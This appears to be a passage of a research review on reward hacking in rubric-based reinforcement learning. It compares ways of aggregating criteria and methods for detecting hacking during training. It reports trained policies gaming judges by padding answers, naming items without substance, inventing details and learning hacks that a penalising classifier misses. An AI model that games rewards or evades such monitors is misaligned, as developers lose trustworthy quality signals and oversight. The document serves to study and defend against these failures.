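When the reward is the sum of the verdicts, an answer that drops its most important advice and names one extra item scores about six points higher. Li, Woo and colleagues analyzed the same incentive with one easy and one hard score, while here it is spread over a much longer list. Grouping removed the gain from naming an item. A weakness of all three rewards is that no rule heavily penalized deleting the advice.

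In the second row, the judge took off 4.5 points for needless tests when it gave one overall score, although no criterion prohibited them. It was apparently applying standards that were not on the list. Some of the benefit of a single score may therefore come from filling gaps in the criteria. The verbatim groups are a cleaner test of aggregation because they leave the judge less room to apply unlisted standards.

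A short calculation shows why grouping works. Suppose three criteria each carry 10% of the total weight. If the verdicts are added, meeting any one of them earns 0.10. If all three must hold, and the policy meets each of them independently, then

gain from meeting one criterion = 0.30 × P(second holds) × P(third holds)

The gain is only 0.012 when the policy meets the other two items in the group 20% of the time, but 0.243 when it meets them 90% of the time. The reward therefore favors finishing a nearly complete group over collecting easy points from many different ones.

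### Grouping criteria with failure clauses

The team's own method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each list of criteria into two to five groups before training. The model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. The description ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group scores zero regardless of the rest of the answer. Each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

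For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the original rubric had 32 criteria. ProRubric turned them into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Fails if the answer, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an emergency | 59 | does not recommend urgent evaluation |
| Possible causes | 118 | lists only harmless explanations |
| Tests to expect | 36 | does not outline the tests |
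| Clear communication | 20 | uses jargon without explaining it |

ProRubric still adds the groups' results together. An answer that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. ProRubric thus reduces the number of parts that can compensate for one another, but passing some groups can still make up for failing another.

ProRubric raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and its coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. It raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's appropriateness from 29.5 to 45.8. It also had the best average over seven benchmarks at both sizes, though its lead over added verdicts was less than two points. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered the smaller policy's appropriateness to 34.5, about the same as with verbatim groups. Replacing all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit within each group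 made almost no difference.

Even with ProRubric, both policies' answers remained less appropriate than the untrained models', and the smaller policy's were still three times as long. Two judges, working without a rubric, compared the smaller policy's answers with the untrained model's. One usually preferred the ProRubric policy's answers, and the other usually preferred the untrained model's.

### Where the pattern did not hold

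Outside medicine, the losses were smaller, and in writing there was no loss at all. For this comparison, the team used the same four criteria in every domain, such as putting the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. The table gives the change in appropriateness from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model:

| Domain | Added verdicts | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
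| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, a single score for the whole list did nearly as well as ProRubric, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Grouping the criteria verbatim did no better in science, and neither did rewriting each criterion separately in ProRubric's style. The aggregation method alone therefore explains little of the loss in science. The science criteria tended to require derivations, and merely naming an item left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 answers.

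It is unclear whether the science policy got worse, because two judges disagreed when they compared its answers with the untrained model's without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in about 90% of the comparisons it decided. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges weighted those qualities differently. Thoroughness can also be the goal, as on ResearchQA, where a good answer covers as much of the research as possible. ProRubric scored slightly below added verdicts on that benchmark.

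### Changing the criteria at every step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still computed the reward as a sum, but at each training step they left out a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria. They scored all the responses in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so the responses were still comparable. The idea comes from dropout in neural networks, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

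Keeping each criterion with probability 1 − f multiplies a response's average lead over its group by 1 − f, but GRPO's standardization cancels a uniform change of scale. The main effect is noise, which depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose two responses are both 4 points ahead, one from a single 4-point criterion and the other from four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore gives the policy a less reliable signal than broad improvement does. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

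They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the gold score. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter policies, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600:

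| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline after the peak but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing to train with dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical score late in training slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the important qualities. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

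Long lists contain fewer distinct requirements than criteria. Grouping criteria with similar wording reduced a 16-item rubric about a childhood elbow injury to five groups. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time, so a trick that satisfies the requirement usually still earns reward. Removing whole groups at once raised the gold score late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

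Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per setting, and in the one setting that was repeated, the gain appeared in only one of the two runs. The 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. That 3.1-point difference between runs is larger than most of the reported gains in medicine. The science results at 8 billion parameters, with gains of 6 to 7 points, are more convincing.

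The gold judge also graded responses against a rubric, so it could detect that GPT-4o-mini was giving undeserved credit, but not that answers were getting worse in ways the criteria didn't cover. Dropout has therefore shown some benefit against judging errors, but its effect on the reversal that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found is unknown.

### Missing criteria or added verdicts?

Developers should write better rubrics if reward hacking comes from missing criteria. But if it comes from adding the verdicts on each criterion into a single score, better rubrics will still fail until developers combine the verdicts differently.

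The best evidence against the sum is that regrouping the same medical criteria, word for word, recovered a third of the loss. The best evidence for missing criteria comes from an additional test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The team added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. These are the resulting appropriateness scores for the 4-billion-parameter policy:

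| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts, added up | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |

When the reward added up the verdicts on each criterion, adding one new criterion helped about as much as regrouping all the old ones. The new criterion also helped under the other rewards, so the two remedies address at least partly different problems. It changed the incentives even before any training. The gain from naming an item without discussing it fell from 7.3 points to 3.0, and the penalty for recommending a needless test rose from zero to 4.6 points.

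This test favored the new criterion, which requires nearly the same things that the physicians' criteria check and, with added verdicts, carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Developers who did not already know what the final evaluation would measure might choose a less useful criterion. The training judge also applied the criterion badly. In a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 52% of the failing verdicts unjustified.

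Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria without knowing the final evaluation. One language model tries to write a bad response that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the response has a serious flaw, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia earns full marks until the rubric gains a criterion about location.

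The revised rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, versus 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. Policies trained with the revised rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The reward was still an equally weighted sum, so better criteria can help without changing how scores are combined. But the attacking model may miss flaws that a policy finds during training.

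In medicine, the evidence supports both explanations, and judging errors add to the damage. In science, regrouping or rewriting the criteria recovered little when done alone, but ProRubric, which does both, recovered about two thirds of the loss. Even with one overall score and the added criterion, the medical policy scored 10 points lower on appropriateness than the model did before training.

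## Diverging attribute scores as a warning sign

Separate scores might at least help a developer notice reward hacking. A rising total shows that the policy is earning more reward, but not which attributes the extra reward comes from. In the mathematics runs where accuracy collapsed as the total rose, checking the accuracy score would have revealed the problem.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching for information. Its reward was the sum of five parts, including correctness and grounding (whether the retrieved text supports the answer). By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The grounding score alone suggested that the agent was improving. Separate scores are useful as a warning only if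 at least one of them still tracks what the policy is getting worse at.

### A monitoring procedure

Monitoring starts before training. The developer chooses a few hundred prompts that training will not use, has the starting policy answer them, and records each head's average score, its spread and its correlation with every other head. At each checkpoint, the current policy answers the same prompts. The developer then measures how far each head has moved:

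shift = (average now − average at the start) / standard deviation at the start

With 400 prompts, the shift has a standard error of about 0.07, so a shift of 0.3 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but one of 0.05 could easily be.

Correlations between attribute scores can change before their averages do. If correctness and completeness scores rise and fall together across the starting policy's responses but not across later ones, the policy may have found a way to raise one without raising the other. A correlation can also shrink harmlessly when nearly every response reaches the top of a scale. Heads that measure almost the same thing add little to this check. Verma similarly says that five reward components that all closely track correctness amount to one.

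Hacking that affects only a few responses may barely change the average score. If 5% of responses lose two points of correctness, the average falls by only 0.1. The developer should therefore also count responses with suspicious score profiles, such as high completeness with low correctness. The developer should define these profiles before training to avoid choosing ones that happen to fit the results.

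When the heads' scores diverge, someone has to read responses to find out why. A useful sample includes responses with the suspicious score profile, random responses from the same checkpoint, and the starting policy's answers to the same prompts, shuffled so the reader can't tell which is which. Random samples are worth checking regularly even when the scores move together, because heads that share an error may never diverge.

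Wang, Tian and colleagues describe Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled changes to a policy's outputs during training. A developer could similarly test attribute heads by deleting a suspected trick from a response and scoring the response again. Any head whose score falls was rewarding the trick or something deleted with it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest finding when a reward hack began by measuring how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints, then looking closely at the stretch where it increases. In one exploratory run, an automated detector that mostly compared the first and last checkpoints detected the hacking but dated its start to step 631, although the best estimate was step 116.

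The procedure will sometimes raise false alarms. With four heads, it tracks four averages and six pairwise correlations. If each had an independent 5% chance of crossing its threshold by luck, at least one would do so at 40% of checkpoints. Setting stricter thresholds or waiting for a signal to persist at two checkpoints in a row reduces false alarms but also delays real ones.

### An invented example

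This example uses invented numbers. A policy trains on the equally weighted average of four heads, each on a scale from 0 to 4. A response has a suspicious profile if it scores at least 3.5 for completeness and at most 1.5 for correctness. The correlation is between the correctness and completeness scores.

| Step | Correctness | Completeness | Coherence | Conciseness | Average | Correlation | Suspicious profiles |
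|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.75 | 0.60 | 3% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.90 | 0.58 | 3% |
| 200 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.00 | 0.45 | 5% |
| 300 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.05 | 0.20 | 14% |
| 400 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.08 | −0.05 | 24% |

The average rises at every checkpoint, so a developer who watched only the reward would keep training. At step 200, correctness has stopped improving and the correlation has fallen from 0.58 to 0.45. With 400 responses, that drop is about 2.5 standard errors, which is worth noting but not conclusive when the developer is tracking ten numbers.

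By step 300, the evidence is much stronger. Correctness has fallen by 0.3, which is about five standard errors if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and suspicious profiles have nearly tripled since step 200. The developer now has people check 50 of the suspicious responses. If 40 contain invented details, the policy has learned to seem thorough by making things up, and the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the reward. If the details are accurate, the alarm was false, and the correctness head is misjudging an unfamiliar kind of answer.

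### Trade-offs and shared errors

Attribute scores can also diverge because two qualities conflict. Shorter answers leave more out, so conciseness and completeness should move in opposite directions whenever the policy changes the length of its answers. In the example, completeness rises by 0.7 and conciseness falls by 0.3 between steps 0 and 200, a loss of about 0.4 points of conciseness per point of completeness gained. If the scores of the starting policy's longer and shorter answers differ by a similar ratio, training has probably just made the answers longer.

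Length does not explain the fall in correctness as easily, because the starting policy's more complete answers also tended to be more correct. Comparing answers of similar length would test this further. Similarly, greater completeness could explain some of the medical policy's loss of conciseness in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but it does not explain the lower factual correctness as easily.

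A real trade-off can still go further than the developer wants. In that case the scores are accurate and the weights are wrong, so the developer should change the weights instead of looking for a flaw in a head.

An error that the heads share is harder to catch because their scores do not diverge. If the invented details in the example also raised the correctness score steadily from 2.8 to 3.6, the average would end at 3.38, the correlation might stay high, and few responses would have the suspicious profile. The scores would look better than those in the table, although the answers would contain the same falsehoods.

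A trick that raises every attribute score brings more reward than one that raises a single score. If both are equally easy to learn, training therefore tends to favor the first, which won't show up as diverging scores.

Wang, Hao and colleagues found that policies exploit a trick sooner when it is more strongly associated with good answers. They planted known biases in a judge and, using data from before the hacking began, divided the odds of each trick appearing in successful answers by its odds in unsuccessful ones. Three tricks with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 took hold by step 116, while two forms of self-praise, with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, took hold only after step 450. The early tricks are probably also harder to detect from diverging scores, because at first they are about as common in good answers as in bad ones.

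### Scores kept out of training

Training favors responses that the reward overrates, so it inflates the errors of every score in the reward. It inflates an outside score only to the extent that the two make the same mistakes. Suppose both scores equal true quality plus a normally distributed error of the same typical size, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. For responses selected by the trained score,

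overstatement of the outside score = ρ × overstatement of the trained score

If the trained score overstates quality by 2 points, an outside score overstates it by 0.4 points when ρ is 0.2 and by 1.6 points when ρ is 0.8. An outside score is therefore a better warning sign if it comes from a sufficiently different source.

When every attribute head being compared contributes to the reward, optimization can distort all of their scores. A head with no weight in the reward is less exposed to this distortion. HelpSteer2's reward gave no weight to the complexity and verbosity heads, so a developer could use them to watch for padding. But they use the same features as the other heads and may share their errors, so a separately trained model, a program or a human check is preferable.

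Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, simulated a computing cluster to test a rule that stops training after two consecutive falls in a held-out score. In the simulation, 60% of the reward-model training runs involved hacking. The table compares this rule with two others:

| Rule | Hacked runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score falls twice in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |
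| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Halfway point reached | 100% | 64.5% |

This was an easy test for the held-out score because the simulation made that score peak and decline in every hacked run and keep rising, apart from noise, in every healthy one. The results therefore do not show how often a real held-out score behaves this way. The rule is also slow. With an evaluation after every 15% of training, at least 15% of the run passes between the peak and the second fall. More frequent evaluation helped. The rule saved 24% of the planned computation when evaluations came every 5% of training, but less than 1% when they came every 30%.

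A warning sign becomes less useful if developers include it in the reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments in which a classifier could detect some hacks but not others. When the reward included a penalty for detected hacks, the policies ended up with a high rate of hacks that the classifier missed. A penalty on suspicious combinations of attribute scores could fail in the same way, by teaching the policy to produce falsehoods that score well on every head.

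Using the warning sign to choose a checkpoint also weakens it, though usually by less. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and the developer measures each one's win rate on 400 prompts, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the measurement errors are independent, the highest measured win rate will overstate that checkpoint's true win rate by about 4.7 points on average. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts would remove this overestimate, but not a bias in the judge. Choosing the checkpoint that a judge scores highest also favors the one that exploits that judge most, so the final evaluation needs a different judge.

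*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise treats selection as a form of optimization. It cites a prompt-optimization experiment in which one prompt change raised the model's explanation-quality score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying wording, without making the model more precise at identifying defects. It also notes that selecting by an imperfect score does no harm if the score is too high by the same amount for every response. No one seems to have published a measurement of how quickly checkpoint selection makes a held-out score unreliable in reward-model training.

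### Detectors based on rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how often a policy's new gains were undeserved. Every 25 steps, they found the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and asked their three-model panel to grade the same responses. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the judge credits ten equally weighted criteria for the first time and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. This is a conservative estimate because it counts only unanimous rejections.

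Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak judge's rate in medicine was already high at the first measurement, so an upward trend is a clearer sign of growing exploitation than any single value.

Like attribute monitoring, the exploitation rate uses a separate verdict on each criterion. But it compares two sources' verdicts on the same criterion, whereas attribute monitoring compares one model's scores for different attributes. The exploitation rate can therefore detect an error that the training judge makes on every criterion at once, as long as the panel does not make the same error. It requires three calls to leading models for each response.

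The same team's self-internalization gap needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The team then measures how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if given the rubric. The measure uses the rubric's text but no attribute scores.

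In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise early in training can easily correlate this strongly, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end. With the weak judge, developers could therefore have used the gap to decide roughly when to stop training.

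The gap could not have revealed flaws that the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of the medical run, although the panel preferred the original model's answers when it graded without the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the gap's timing would vary between runs.

### Detectors based on a reward model's features

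Attribute heads compress a response's features into a few numbers. For example, five linear heads on 4,096 features can register changes in at most five independent directions. Some researchers look for hacking in the features themselves.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a scalar reward model with an information bottleneck. This is a layer that learns to keep what helps predict preferences and discard the rest. They then measured how far each response lies from the starting policy's responses in the compressed features:

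distance² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the response's list of compressed features, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the starting policy's features. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to changes in features that normally vary little. For example, a change of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but five standard deviations for one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

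The method flags a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses should lie that far from their mean, assuming their features are normally distributed. With ordinary reward models, the share of responses flagged, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

Miao and colleagues tested the measure on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked if they were overly cautious, off target, or long-winded and repetitive. The responses it labeled as hacked lay far from the starting policy's responses across 15 datasets, while the others mostly stayed close. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably indicate hacking, so the detector seems to depend on the bottleneck.

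Outliers may not be hacks, because a policy that learned a better way to answer would also move away from its starting point. The test is also limited to familiar kinds of hacking because it relies on GPT-4's list of faults. When Miao and colleagues added a penalty to the reward based on the same distance, MOP stayed low. This is weak evidence that hacking had stopped, because the policy was being trained to keep that distance small. Their separate comparisons of response quality are better evidence that the penalty helped.

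*IR³* (Interpretable Reward Reconstruction and Rectification; Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a method for detecting reward hacking after training. It trains a new reward model to pick out the trained policy's response from a set that also contains four responses from the policy before training. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal state with a few active features, then splits the new model's score into contributions that people can inspect.

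The method flags a feature if it raises the score and contributes unusually much to known hacked examples, by more than two standard deviations. The flagged features' total contribution is the hacking score for a response. The table shows the probability that a hacked response gets a higher hacking score than a normal one, where guessing gives 0.5. It compares this with using the reward itself or a simple rule, such as length:

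| Kind of hacking | Reward | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overoptimization | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

These figures are good for ranking responses, but a developer would still face many false alarms if hacking were rare. Suppose the probability is 0.9 and both kinds of response have normally distributed hacking scores with the same spread. A threshold that catches 80% of hacked responses would also flag about 17% of normal ones. If 5% of responses were hacked, only about one in five flagged responses would actually be hacked.

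IR³ does not use attribute scores, even when the original reward model has them. Beigi and colleagues tried to reconstruct five reward models with it, including ArmoRM, which scores 19 named attributes. The reconstruction of ArmoRM gives only a total score and a set of learned features, and the total's rank correlation with ArmoRM's was 0.81, the lowest of the five. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of hacking, which makes it less useful against unfamiliar tricks.

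### Testing divergence itself

No published study appears to have measured the false alarms, misses or lead time of using divergence between attribute heads to detect reward hacking, so how well this monitoring would work is unknown.

The planted-bias experiments come closest to testing this warning sign. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 for using one planted trick. They dated the start of hacking to the point where the average bonus passed a threshold and the trick had become common among high-scoring responses. The policy learned to hack in six of eight settings. The detectors could see the policy's responses but not the two parts of the reward, so the researchers used the separate scores to establish when hacking began but did not test whether those scores could detect it.

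The best detector was a language-model agent that chose which checkpoints to inspect and ran its own analyses. It found the hacking in all six runs, with an average timing error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor read three responses, along with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced checkpoints. It missed the hacking in three runs, and showing it the total score did not help. The policy hacked in all six runs, so the test could not measure false alarms on runs without hacking.

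Other studies have measured lead time with signals other than attribute scores. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a score from directly probing the policy crossed its threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained rate of 25%. This suggests that early warning is possible, at least with this kind of signal.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) is a useful model for reporting such a test, although it concerns the different problem of harmful behavior that emerges during fine-tuning on examples. In 24 cases where both the alarm and the danger occurred, the alarm came before the danger in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The average lead was 0.4 steps. The false-positive rate was 2.0%. All five false positives came from runs that later became dangerous, so they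 might also count as early warnings.

A similar test for attribute heads would need both hacked and healthy runs, with an independent gold score to tell them apart. Researchers would set the alarm thresholds on some runs and apply them unchanged to others. They would also need to compare the alarm with a single held-out score that takes about as much compute, since a developer with a good held-out score may gain little from monitoring the heads too.
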